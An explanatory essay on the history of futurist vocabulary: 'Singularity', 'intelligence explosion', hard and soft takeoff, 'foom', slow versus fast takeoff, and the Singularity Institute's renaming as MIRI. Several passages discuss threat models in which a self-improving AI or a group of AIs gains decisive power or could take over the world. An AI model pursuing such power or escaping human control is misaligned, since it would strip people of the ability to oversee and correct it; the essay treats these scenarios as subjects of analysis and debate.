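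In the video *Against The Singularity*, Tyler proposed the name "intelligence revolution", following historians' use of "revolution" for the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions. He expected such a revolution, probably followed soon by a "nanotechnology revolution". If the events were dramatic enough, he would accept "takeover". He doubted that any credible historian would ever write about "the technological singularity". He also rejected the defense that "singular" just means unique, because the Second World War and the moon landings were unique too and nobody calls them singularities.

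Hanson had done the opposite, calling the agricultural and industrial revolutions singularities. Tyler thought this pandered to pseudoscience, but both usages put the arrival of intelligent machines in a series with earlier changes. Vinge thought the series misleading, and his closest comparison was the rise of humans among the animals. "Revolution" is the better word if the next change resembles the last two, but it may be too weak if Vinge was right. It also shares the problem Templeton saw in "paradigm shift", because advertisers have long called products revolutionary.

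Still, "revolution" shows that a strange metaphor can become ordinary. The word came from astronomy, where a revolution brings a planet back to where it started. It now also means a change after which things don't go back to how they were, which is almost the opposite, but few people notice. If enough people used "singularity" for long enough, Tyler's complaint about its mathematical meaning might seem as pedantic as objecting to "revolution".

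Tyler also wrote that the terminology "makes the futurists that use it look incompetent". In the video he called it marketing masquerading as science, because the people who used it usually had something to sell. Some, he thought, said the future would be bad and needed stopping, some that it would be great and needed support, and others that it would be so weird that people needed help to understand it. He trusted an institution less when it associated itself with the word. He offered no evidence about how others reacted, but an organization trying to persuade scientists would have had reason to worry about listeners like him.

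### Three schools

In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky kept the word "Singularity" but wanted people to stop mixing up the claims they made with it. He distinguished three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong one.

Accelerating change was the school of Kurzweil and John Smart. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict roughly when AI will arrive.

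Vinge's school was the event horizon, which holds that minds greater than human ones will make the future different in kind. In the strong version, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable because predicting what a mind will do requires being at least as smart, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing as well as it does. But anyone can predict that Deep Blue will beat an ordinary player, so the example doesn't show that everything about the future would be unpredictable.

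Yudkowsky put Good and himself in the third school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that smarter minds can make minds even smarter. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed all this into "Singularity paste". He also rejected definitions that came without an argument. The Extropians had once defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down, and he asked what was supposed to follow from that.

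His labels make clear what people are arguing about, but they also make "Singularity" unnecessary, because people can say "intelligence explosion" or "accelerating change" instead of a word that might mean either. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, drew this conclusion after Kurzweil announced his Singularity University in 2009. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reported that Anissimov thought the competing schools had left the word without any useful meaning. He cared about superintelligence, and expected it to matter enormously regardless of whether the rest of technology was speeding up, slowing down or "moving sideways". Futurismic suspected that he and others also wanted to get away from Kurzweil's showmanship. Yudkowsky eventually wrote on his website that the term had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and told readers to "forget the word".

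### The Rapture for nerds

Yudkowsky also described a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he called Apocalyptism. He attributed it to people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article and knew only that some nerds were expecting something huge. He imagined such a reader concluding that it was "geek religion".

The usual form of this joke is "the Rapture of the nerds". Mockery of the Singularity dates back to at least the spring of 1994, when the magazine Science Fiction Eye, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, described enthusiasm for it as an illness. The phrase appears as "the Rapture for nerds" in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where a character uses it to mock people who have left humanity behind. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with the first use. But in an online discussion,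 *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), the novelist Charles Stross reported that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where.

The joke may have started among the people it makes fun of. Williams (1999) reported in the magazine Red Herring, in *On our way to the technorapture*, that Extropians jokingly used the word "technorapture". MacLeod's version also spread quickly. Shalizi (1999) used it that September as a gloss on "Singularity" in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* uses "the rapture of the geeks", and Stross and Doctorow called their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023), a blogger traced the nickname to that novel, though the nickname is fourteen years older. He complained that the religious meaning had taken over, leaving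 no word for technological change that feeds on itself until even the near future is unpredictable.

Kelly took the comparison seriously. In both stories, a sudden event will soon give people repaired bodies, great wisdom and endless life without dying first. He also wrote that some critics said "the Spike" to hint at this, but Broderick had chosen that name because it was catchy. The parallel fits Kurzweil, who expected people who lived long enough to become immortal. It fits Vinge much less well, because he thought the Singularity might be a catastrophe for everybody. One believer, Singularity Utopia (2011), replied in *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* that the Singularity was the opposite of religion, because it meant confidence in human abilities rather than faith in supernatural ones. That is a fair distinction about what would cause the event, but the joke is about what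 people hope it will bring. Williams described a couple, from a book by Alex Heard, who did not exercise and ate all the red meat they wanted because they expected science to defeat aging within twenty-five years.

By 2014 the religious overtones had become a standard reason to give up the word. That year a Popular Science article called the Singularity a matter of faith and described the novelist Ramez Naam as a skeptic. The futurist George Dvorsky, who disagreed with the article, challenged Naam to a debate, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* Naam, who had suggested "event fog" on the Extropians list in 1997, believed that people could in principle build machines smarter than themselves, but he didn't think such machines deserved so grand a name. He said that a singularity is "a divide-by-zero moment", and that being twice as smart as a human doesn't let anyone become infinitely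 smart.

Dvorsky answered that nobody was predicting infinity, only a rise to something very high in a fairly short time. Naam replied that in that case they should stop using the word "Singularity". He complained that people meant different things by it and that it had a quasi-religious air, which led them to invoke it as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty. He also doubted that the rise would be so fast, because for many problems, he said, exponentially more computing power brings only linear progress. For example, if each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items.

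Dvorsky still thought that AI might do great damage quickly, but he agreed that the time was right to retire the name because it "describes what we don't know rather than what we do know". He suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" or "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies", and Naam was delighted. The first adds "Machine" to Good's phrase, which leaves out Vinge's other routes, such as improving the human brain. The second is long for a headline, at thirteen syllables, and it describes a population of AI systems without indicating how fast they arrive.

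### Why people kept the word

Kurzweil's book is the simplest explanation for why people kept using "Singularity". By its fifteenth anniversary, it had sold 255,000 copies and was in print in 17 languages, according to his anniversary page. Templeton admitted in 2008 that the book had left people "more wedded to the term than before". Of the proposed replacements, only Broderick's had a similar book behind it, and he used "Singularity" in that book too.

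The critics also wanted different things from a new name: Templeton wanted a picture of something people could not understand, Tyler a term that historians would accept, and Dvorsky a description of the machines. A name that satisfied one of them would probably have disappointed the others. They all had to use the old word to make clear what they were attacking, which is why it appears in the title of nearly every essay against it.

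Some people valued the word "Singularity" for the drama that others disliked. In *What Is the Singularity?*, the economist Ted Chu (2014) was glad that such a catchy word was spreading the idea of a posthuman future, but thought that for most people it meant a frightening future that they could neither understand nor be part of.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, dealt with this by adding an adjective. His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that the world was so far much less weird than one might expect. The title and opening sentence use three of the competing names, "singularity", "event horizon" and "takeoff", none in quite its earlier sense. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman's horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, whereas Vinge and Bostrom used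 the term for a limit on what people can foresee. The black hole comparison only partly suits Altman's calm tone, because a traveler may cross the horizon calmly, but what lies beyond it is not gentle. Without the metaphor, a gentle singularity is much like the "surge" that Max More had proposed as an alternative to the Singularity.

Others have kept the word in the same way. In May 2026, *Import AI 458*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, included a short story about what "a positive singularity" might look like (Clark, 2026). That July, *Fortune* reported that comments by Altman and Elon Musk had brought new attention to a term "once associated mostly with science fiction".

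## Takeoff and foom: names for the speed of the change

Vernor Vinge was using both "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" by 2 September 1998. On that day Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, told the Extropians list where to read Vinge's replies to thirteen people who had commented on his Singularity. Those replies contain both terms. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, meaning a slow transition, and feared a "hard take-off" during an arms race. He imagined two countries with military projects to build a superhuman mind, each sure that the first to succeed would win permanently. In the last hours of the race, both would take very big risks, which he thought might end in extinction.

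He did not define either term, so he may have expected readers to know them already. "Soft" described the pace of change, not how well people would fare. One of his examples was a forecast by Hans Moravec in which people of the old kind keep the Earth while "hardball competition rules elsewhere".

Two weeks later, Vinge told the list that he saw three broad possibilities for the future: no Singularity, a hard takeoff or a soft takeoff. If he had to bet, he wrote, he would bet on "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", meaning that superhuman intelligence would emerge from many small systems working together. A hard takeoff could therefore happen in many places at once, although later writers mostly imagined it inside one machine.

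"Takeoff" was already a technical term in economics, where W. W. Rostow had applied it in the 1950s to the stage at which a country's growth begins to sustain itself. Vinge may have had this use in mind, or he may have been thinking only of aircraft. "Hard" and "soft" suit landings better than takeoffs, but the pair caught on. In December 2001, Jones (2001) told the Extropians list in *how shall the singularity take off?* that the hard takeoff was perhaps the best-known model of the Singularity. He wondered whether an AI might appear that wanted to stop the growth of AI, as some people want to stop the growth of knowledge. The result might be a soft takeoff, or a few failed "Spikelets" before Broderick's Spike.

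Yudkowsky defined "hard takeoff" in two different ways in 2001. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* defines it as a mind going from human-equivalent intelligence or less to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". In August of that year, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, told the SL4 list that an AI is in a hard takeoff once it is improving itself without significant further help from people and will not stop until it is well past human intelligence. This second definition has no time limit, so it would include an AI that took fifty years to get there unaided. It would exclude an AI that reached superintelligence in three days with engineers supplying new ideas throughout, which the glossary's definition would include.

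The second definition was useful to the people Yudkowsky was writing for, who hoped to build such an AI. He wanted them to finish making it friendly before the hard takeoff began, so they needed to know when the AI would no longer depend on them, rather than how many hours the rest would take.

Yudkowsky was less careful in describing a slow takeoff. In May 2001, Samantha Atkins objected on the Extropians list that the "fast path" assumed a lot of magic. Yudkowsky replied that on the slow path an AI reaches the human level and then "basically hangs around in the same place for the next fifty years", which he called silly. But that describes a halt, and someone who expects a slow takeoff can expect AI to improve in each of those fifty years.

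By 2003 "hard takeoff" was also coming to mean the self-improvement of a single machine. In a message that Bill Hibbard quoted on SL4 that May, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that believers in a hard takeoff expected a radical insight into AI design, followed by the self-improvement of "a particular AI system". Believers in a soft takeoff, he wrote, expected people to approach true AI gradually.

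In his September 2005 talk, Vinge gave the terms durations. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors". The lack of warning matters as much as the speed, because a government with a year's notice could prepare for a four-day event. Vinge compared the onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and suggested that a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of some innocent experiment. He thought a soft takeoff was more likely if people used computers to make themselves more intelligent, since researchers could then keep up for longer.

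In a 2008 interview, which *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) published after his death, Vinge said that most of his friends did not believe in the hundred hours. He found the idea very scary but imaginable, and mentioned the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet in 2003. He recalled that within about 20 minutes it had reached nearly all the machines it could infect. The worm shows how fast software can spread through existing computers. It is weaker evidence about how fast software can become more intelligent, because every copy of Slammer was the same.

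Vinge also recalled in that interview that when he met Moravec in 1982, Moravec agreed with everything except the name "singularity". Moravec argued that someone taking part in the transition would find it smooth, and he intended to "ride that curve". If he was right, whether a takeoff is hard depends partly on whether the observer is taking part in it.

### Foom

"Foom" imitates the sound of something suddenly bursting into flames. In AI it became the informal word for a very fast takeoff in which one system keeps improving itself, a process called recursive self-improvement. The word is best known from a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Its foreword explains "foom" as generally intelligent AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly.

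Hanson doubted this would happen, but he used the word in the titles of two posts, "AI Go Foom" and "Emulations Go Foom". The second title refers to copies of human brains running on computers, so even in 2008 "foom" did not always mean an AI rewriting itself. Yudkowsky used the word too, though he called one of his posts "Hard Takeoff".

Much of the debate was about where the improvement would happen. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps them to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood very early that computer tools could be used to improve one another, and he had a skilled team working on this. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s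 and never came to dominate any industry. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single one, should do better.

Yudkowsky answered that human brains had once taken over the world, and that the difference lay mostly in how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. Engelbart's mouse made his engineers a little more productive but did not make them smarter. In a post titled "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson should have called it "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

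Speed and location are connected. Suppose one laboratory is four weeks ahead of another and both improve at the same rate. If capabilities double every year, the leader's systems are about 5% better than its rival's. If they double every week, the leader's are 16 times better, and the leader may be able to do as it likes. But if the rival can copy each advance within a week, the gap is only a factor of two, even at that speed. Hanson listed information leaks for this reason, and he thought they had become much more common over history.

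"Foom" thus adds two claims to Vinge's definition of "hard takeoff": the AI improves itself, and it does so in one place. But the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *AI takeoff* treats an AI "going FOOM" as another name for a hard takeoff, which it describes as a local increase in capability over minutes, days or months. Vinge's definition doesn't allow for anything close to months.

On LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, one reader asked why people always wrote "foom" in capitals, and whether they could find a name that did not sound as if an overexcited science fiction fan had picked it. Another agreed but had trouble finding one, because "intelligence explosion" might also refer to the kind of exponential growth Kurzweil wrote about, and "hard takeoff" described the acceleration but not its cause. One reply was that people might be better off without a single word, because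 most of what they want to discuss under "foom" applies either to any sudden jump, even one caused by finding a cache of ancient technology, or to any self-improving AI, even a slow one. Having to mention both suddenness and self-improvement would make people check whether they needed both. Someone answered that people discussed the combination so often that they needed a short name for it.

Nobody in that exchange defended the sound of the word "foom", which may have made the idea harder to take seriously. Another LessWrong commenter later remembered meeting many people who dismissed Yudkowsky's foom as silly and unbelievable, and recommended Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff" as the sensible alternative. He told them that Christiano had compared slow takeoff to the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed. If the industrial revolution took 150 years, a slow takeoff would take a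 year and a half.

### Slow, moderate and fast

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These ranges don't cover a takeoff of several weeks. Bostrom cared about duration because it limits what people can do in response, such as whether governments have time to negotiate a treaty.

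He also gave a formula for what the duration depends on:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does the research itself, so the effort doubles whenever its intelligence doubles. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also doubles each time, the two cancel, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. A system can therefore improve itself without a fast takeoff, so predicting "foom" requires an assumption about recalcitrance as well as feedback.

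Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used "slow" differently in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which no one living has seen for the world as a whole. Most people who lived through a takeoff lasting a few years would probably not call it slow, and on Bostrom's scale it would be moderate.

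Christiano argued that AI would be extremely useful before it became overwhelmingly powerful, so its effects would build up along a continuous curve. He concluded that AI would affect the world more, and sooner, in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. For example, on a scale where AI stands at 1 today, superintelligence might stand at 1,024, which is ten doublings away. On the "slow" curve, AI helps with AI research from the start. The first doubling takes two years, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. On the "fast" curve, AI doesn't help researchers until it reaches 128. Each doubling up to that level takes two years, and then the last three happen in a week.

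| Level reached | "Slow" curve | "Fast" curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.9 years | 6 years |
| 128 | 7.9 years | 14 years |
| 1,024 | 8.9 years | 14 years and a week |

The slow curve takes about a year to cover the final stretch and the fast curve only a week, but the slow curve reaches superintelligence five years earlier because AI helps with research early on. If AI never sped up research and every doubling took two years, progress would still be smooth, but superintelligence would be twenty years away.

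The dispute matters largely because a gradual takeoff would give people warning. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) explained that in a slow takeoff everyone could see a terrifying change under way before it became catastrophic. Researchers could test AIs slightly below the human level, and governments would have time to join in, though he expected them to muddle through as usual. He also noted that a graph of British economic output looks like one smooth exponential, with no visible industrial revolution. Yet the people who moved from farms to factories would have found the change abrupt.

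### Smooth and sharp

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon (2024), who helps to run LessWrong, complained that he had long misunderstood the term, assuming that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. He thought the confusion arose because Christiano expected both a smooth takeoff and a later date for powerful AI, so readers took "slow" to cover both. Raemon weakly expected smooth takeoffs to finish sooner, for the reason the two curves illustrate. He wrote that people on LessWrong had wasted a great deal of time arguing past one another, and that policymakers just beginning to learn about AI would do the same. He offered to bet money that the word would have real consequences.

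Raemon had suggested "smooth" and "sharp" years before. He was also happy with "soft" and "hard", which had more history and which people were less likely to mishear as "short". "Continuous" and "discontinuous" were accurate, but he didn't expect anyone to keep using words with so many syllables. When a reader objected that anyone who wants to change the vocabulary should pick one option, he answered that he had tried to three years earlier, but couldn't choose between his two favorite pairs and never published the post. This time he held a poll and let readers add their own pairs. The entries included "economic/atomic", "steep/shallow" and "hare/tortoise", which conveys that the slow one may win.

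Several commenters thought "smooth" was misleading too. One worried that it sounded pleasant and proposed "exponential" and "explosive" instead. Another thought "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" all suggested that ordinary people would have time to notice what was happening and keep control, though even a smooth takeoff might look abrupt to them. He preferred "external" for progress that runs through the economy and "internal" for improvement hidden inside an AI system. Raemon thought these terms were too tied to particular mechanisms. He also thought people should not try too hard to control what a term implies, because everyone would then compete to spread words that favored their own side. He still considered "slow" worth opposing because it actively misled people.

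The most serious objection came from a commenter who argued that people need to know the time between the first AI that can transform the world and the first that is far superior to people in general, rather than how smooth the progress is. Suppose the earlier system takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and the later one 10³⁴. If developers can afford three times as much computing each year, the two arrive about a year apart, even if both are decades away and progress is perfectly smooth. Calling this takeoff "smooth" would be correct, but people wouldn't learn from it that they had only a year. The commenter also disliked measuring a takeoff by economic growth, since AI might become vastly superhuman through software alone before growth reached even 25% a year. Christiano's test also gives an odd result if a disaster strikes three years into a boom. The disaster would prevent the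 four-year doubling, so the takeoff would not count as slow no matter how gradually AI had improved.

"Long" and "short" takeoff would describe duration directly. But people already speak of long and short "timelines", meaning the time until powerful AI arrives, and one commenter thought the phrases were too similar. Someone agreed in a reply that the real problem might be how similar the words "takeoff" and "timelines" are.

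Other commenters wanted to give up pairs such as "slow" and "fast". One noted that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. He preferred to name a starting point and an end point and then estimate the time between them. For his own work he used the period from "wakeup", when senior officials realize what is coming, to the first AIs that could take over the world together if they wanted to. Both points are vague, but a government can act only between them, so officials would learn more from an estimate of eight months than from the word "fast". A shorter version of the same idea was to say "days-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff". This seems the best of the suggestions, since listeners can understand it without a glossary.

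Even measuring a takeoff in days leaves out Moravec's point about the observer. A commenter distinguished a takeoff's speed "by the stars", as an astronomer might time it, from its speed relative to people. If people can learn from AIs and use them to understand the next ones, a takeoff that would overwhelm them today might seem manageable when it comes. He did not expect people to keep up, because he thought an AI's ways of thinking would be too alien. Someone else preferred to ask whether a takeoff would be concentrated in one project or distributed across many, since people who explain why speed matters often end up talking about concentrated power. That was largely the question Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2008.

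Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had earlier tried to keep the existing words but give each one a separate job. In an exchange on Twitter, Jeffrey Ladish asked whether "singularity" was still useful, given that many people still expected an intelligence explosion, "even if it's 'slow'". Bensinger replied with three definitions, each narrower than the last:

- "Rapid capability gain" is a passage from AI with little impact to AI with an astronomically large one that is fast in absolute terms.
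- "Hard takeoff" is rapid capability gain that is also discontinuous.
- "Intelligence explosion" is a hard takeoff that happens through recursive self-improvement. He treated "foom" as a synonym.

These definitions make some disputes easier to state. If AI went from useful to overwhelming in six months along a continuous curve, Bensinger could call it rapid capability gain and deny that it was a hard takeoff, while Christiano's readers would no longer have to call it slow. Christiano measured capability by its effects because, as Yudkowsky had told him, AI becomes superhuman "in bits and pieces". For example, a program that plays chess better than any person but can do little else is neither above nor below the human level.

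The last definition is harder to accept because it rules out a slow intelligence explosion, which Ladish had just said some people expected, and requires a break in the curve that Good never required. On the "slow" curve in the table, AI improves AI from beginning to end, yet under Bensinger's terms it would not count as an intelligence explosion. Ladish complained instead that "intelligence explosion" sounds like a process, when he wanted a word for the outcome. Nate Soares, also of the institute, answered that he still used "singularity" for the event and "post-singularity" for the time after it.

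The older words have stayed in use. "Hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" were common enough by 2008 for Templeton to base "the Takeoff" on them, and the Future of Life Institute was still using "fast takeoff" in 2025. Some people have also begun to use "takeoff speed" to mean how quickly AI changes the wider world. In this sense, someone who expects human-level AI within five years but little economic effect for decades believes in a very slow takeoff.

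Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", without an adjective such as "soft" or "hard". His claim met neither Christiano's test nor Yudkowsky's definition of August 2001, because world output was not close to doubling in four years and AI systems still needed much human help to improve. Vinge's soft takeoff of 2005 fits the remark better, because people living through one could reasonably disagree about whether it had begun.

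## Organisations that dropped the word Singularity

An organization with an awkward term in its name often doesn't get the chance to explain it, because donors, journalists and job applicants see the name first. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute kept its name for twelve years, and some of its supporters came to dislike the name.

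One supporter of the Singularity Institute wrote on LessWrong of often being somewhat embarrassed to mention its full name, because many people took "singularity" as "a red flag for 'crazy'". Another agreed, and expected the word to become "a connotational dumping ground" for every futuristic prediction that sounded cool. This second supporter told strangers that the institute was an "artificial intelligence think-tank". Michael Vassar, at one time its president, called it a "decision theory think-tank" on Twitter, which mentioned neither AI nor the Singularity.

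The words "for Artificial Intelligence" in the name had also stopped fitting the institute's work. They made sense in 2000, when Yudkowsky had just proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, but ten years later the institute was mostly warning people about AI. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the eventual new name, one reader joked that the institute could have declared itself "for or against Artificial Intelligence", depending on which seemed wiser that day.

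### The 2012 thread

In 2012 the institute asked LessWrong readers for other names in a post called *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. The post opened with a story about a potential supporter who had found the institute's website and sent its short summary to an AI researcher, asking whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading further, sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves. But the summary was about Good's intelligence explosion and did not mention accelerating change, and the institute's researchers mostly took no position on Moore's law.

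According to the post, the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book led most people to take "the singularity" to mean accelerating change. One of the institute's friends in Britain never used the word when he talked about the dangers of AI, because the people he knew thought that kind of singularity was "a bit mental".

The institute had contributed to this confusion. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Kurzweil founded in 2006 with the investor Peter Thiel, according to a press release from Singularity University (2012). People who heard about the institute through the Summit had good reason to connect it with Kurzweil.

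Yudkowsky had tried to deal with the problem in 2007 by sorting talk of the Singularity into three schools. A reader of the thread explained that this didn't work well in conversation, because someone who already associates the word with Kurzweil's curves can dismiss the distinctions as "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people who obsess over technology. Listeners have to take the subject fairly seriously before they think it worth learning three meanings of one word.

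Several readers doubted that the name was the problem. One pointed out that the summary's first paragraph described AI that would "snowball" past some threshold, so a researcher who skimmed it might have thought of Kurzweil even without the name. Another suggested simply adding a sentence to the summary to rule out the wrong meaning. A harsher critic thought the institute's people hurt its credibility more than its name did, and claimed that two of its advisers were trying to build general AI while the institute warned that doing so without a proof of safety was extremely dangerous.

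The name also had advantages. It attracted people who were "at home with weird ideas", some of them very able, and it set the institute apart from the many academic centers for AI. One reader asked whether there was rigorous evidence for changing it, since the institute seemed to be considering "an expensive and risky move on the basis of mere anecdote".

That was a fair description of the evidence, though some of the anecdotes were relevant. One reader had personally encountered a prestigious academic who dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. The institute wanted to recruit and persuade people like that, so even a few cases could matter.

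### Good, Friendly and CRISIS

Readers proposed dozens of names and found something wrong with most of them.

| Proposed name | What readers objected to |
|---|---|
| The Center for AI Safety | "Safety" seemed a bit juvenile, and might bring Hollywood films to mind |
| The I. J. Good Institute | Few people had heard of Good, and one reader found the name pretentious |
| Beneficial Architectures Research | It suggested better buildings, or protection from earthquakes |
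| A.I. Impacts Research | It seemed incomplete, or read like a sentence |
| Center for Friendly Artificial Intelligence Research | "Friendly" was a technical term that would seem naive to strangers |
| CRISIS, for "Catastrophic Risks in Self Improving Software" | It was too much like Hollywood, and "bland but respectable" would be better |

One reader defended the name "I. J. Good Institute", arguing that outsiders would hear only a man's name with a mildly pleasant sound. The reader would have been less keen if the statistician had been called "I J Bad".

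"Center for AI Safety" seemed to be the favorite. The institute didn't take the name, but another organization did ten years later. In 2023 that organization published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, and many leading AI researchers signed it. LessWrong readers, who were insiders, had guessed that outsiders would find "safety" too juvenile, but these researchers evidently did not. The subject had become much more respectable since 2012, though, which may have helped the word more than the reverse.

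One reader argued that if GiveWell, which recommends charities after comparing them, had called itself GiveToMalariaCauses, outsiders would assume its founders had started with a passion for malaria. The reader thought a broad name such as "The Center for Reducing Existential Risk" would suggest that the institute had considered many dangers and settled on AI because it was the worst. Another reader thought any mention of safety or friendliness was a mistake, and wanted a name that suggested advanced technical research and prestige, like the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

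### The sale and the new name

Although the word "Singularity" embarrassed some of the institute's supporters, the post had predicted that the institute would almost certainly keep its name for at least the next year. That December, the institute agreed to change it because it had found a buyer. Singularity University, a school Kurzweil had co-founded to teach people about fast-moving technologies, bought the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. Most of the money went into a separate fund for a team to work on the mathematics of safe AI, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

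Both organizations attributed the renaming to people confusing them with each other. One person who had represented the institute reported meeting this confusion in almost every conversation with people who didn't know both organizations well, including nearly every journalist. Someone who had just heard a brief explanation of the sale still wrote to offer a product, thinking the institute had bought the Summit rather than sold it. Another reader was less convinced that the confusion was common, having seen the mistake online only once, in a British newspaper.

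The institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). The announcement did not mention cranks or embarrassment, and it said that staff and supporters naturally had positive associations with the old name, although some of them plainly did not. The institute had just sold that name to an organisation it expected to keep working with, so calling the name a liability would have been tactless.

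The institute had tested names in the meantime. It expected complaints that "MIRI" did not describe its work in any detail, and replied that its market research had found this to be "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organization's work can change, so its name should be very general, like the Santa Fe Institute's.

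This advice counted against nearly every name suggested in the thread. "Safety", "risk reduction", "ethics" and "friendly" describe what an organization hopes to achieve, so they commit its employees to a view about what is wrong with AI. "Machine intelligence research" names only the subject, so a mathematician could put it on a résumé without seeming to have an opinion about whether AI will end the human era.

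Most of the LessWrong readers who discussed the new name, MIRI, liked it, but not strongly. One called it adequate and not especially inspiring, and another relayed a suggestion that "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" would have been cooler. Someone who disliked the change admitted that this might be nostalgia. Another commenter replied by asking whether, if the institute had always been MIRI, changing its name to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence would seem like a good idea. This test isn't quite fair, as the commenter acknowledged, because there is some value in keeping any name. Another reader looked up the acronym and found a *Star Trek* episode called "Miri", in which a catastrophe has left a planet to children who think they are immune and refuse to help. A member of the institute swore that nobody there had known about the episode.

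### Good's phrase in the institute's writing

The institute had begun to change the wording of its publications before it changed its name. Yudkowsky's proposal of 1999 had "Singularity" in the title, while the summary of 2010 used Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion". In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, and his colleague Anna Salamon published a chapter called "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", though the academic book it appeared in was called *Singularity Hypotheses*.

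Good's phrase suited their three-step argument. They asked first whether people were likely to build human-level AI before 2100, then whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and finally what it would do to the things people value. The answer to one question did not settle the next. "Singularity" would have been a poor name for the middle step, because many readers would have taken it to cover all three, and Kurzweil's dates as well. The paper gave no date for human-level AI. The Singularity Institute's summary of its own view, which a later study shared, was that nobody could confidently say whether AI was near or far off. A paper about the Singularity that didn't say when it would come might have disappointed people who had read Kurzweil.

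Yudkowsky made the same substitution on his own website. He recalls that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the institute began, mentions the word's "unsavory connotations", and explains that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". He then introduces Good's phrase and uses that instead. The early meaning was a little broader than he recalls. Marc Stiegler was already using "Singularity" for overwhelming technological change in 1989, and Yudkowsky's own 1996 essay, or at least its later versions, started from the doubling of computing speed.

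The change in wording also spread beyond the institute. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the subject, describes "singularity" as inconsistently used and "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community". A few people in that community, such as Nate Soares of MIRI, still find the term useful, and MIRI's blog, which hosts the essay on the three schools, still has a "singularity" tag.

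### SingularityWatch and Singularity University

John Smart, who in 2001 had defined the Singularity by the speed of change, also dropped the word from his website's name. He started SingularityWatch.com in 1999, according to Edge's *John Smart*, and was still sending audiences to it in May 2003. By the end of 2005, his biography on Invitation to ETI's *Who We Are* gave the address as accelerationwatch.com.

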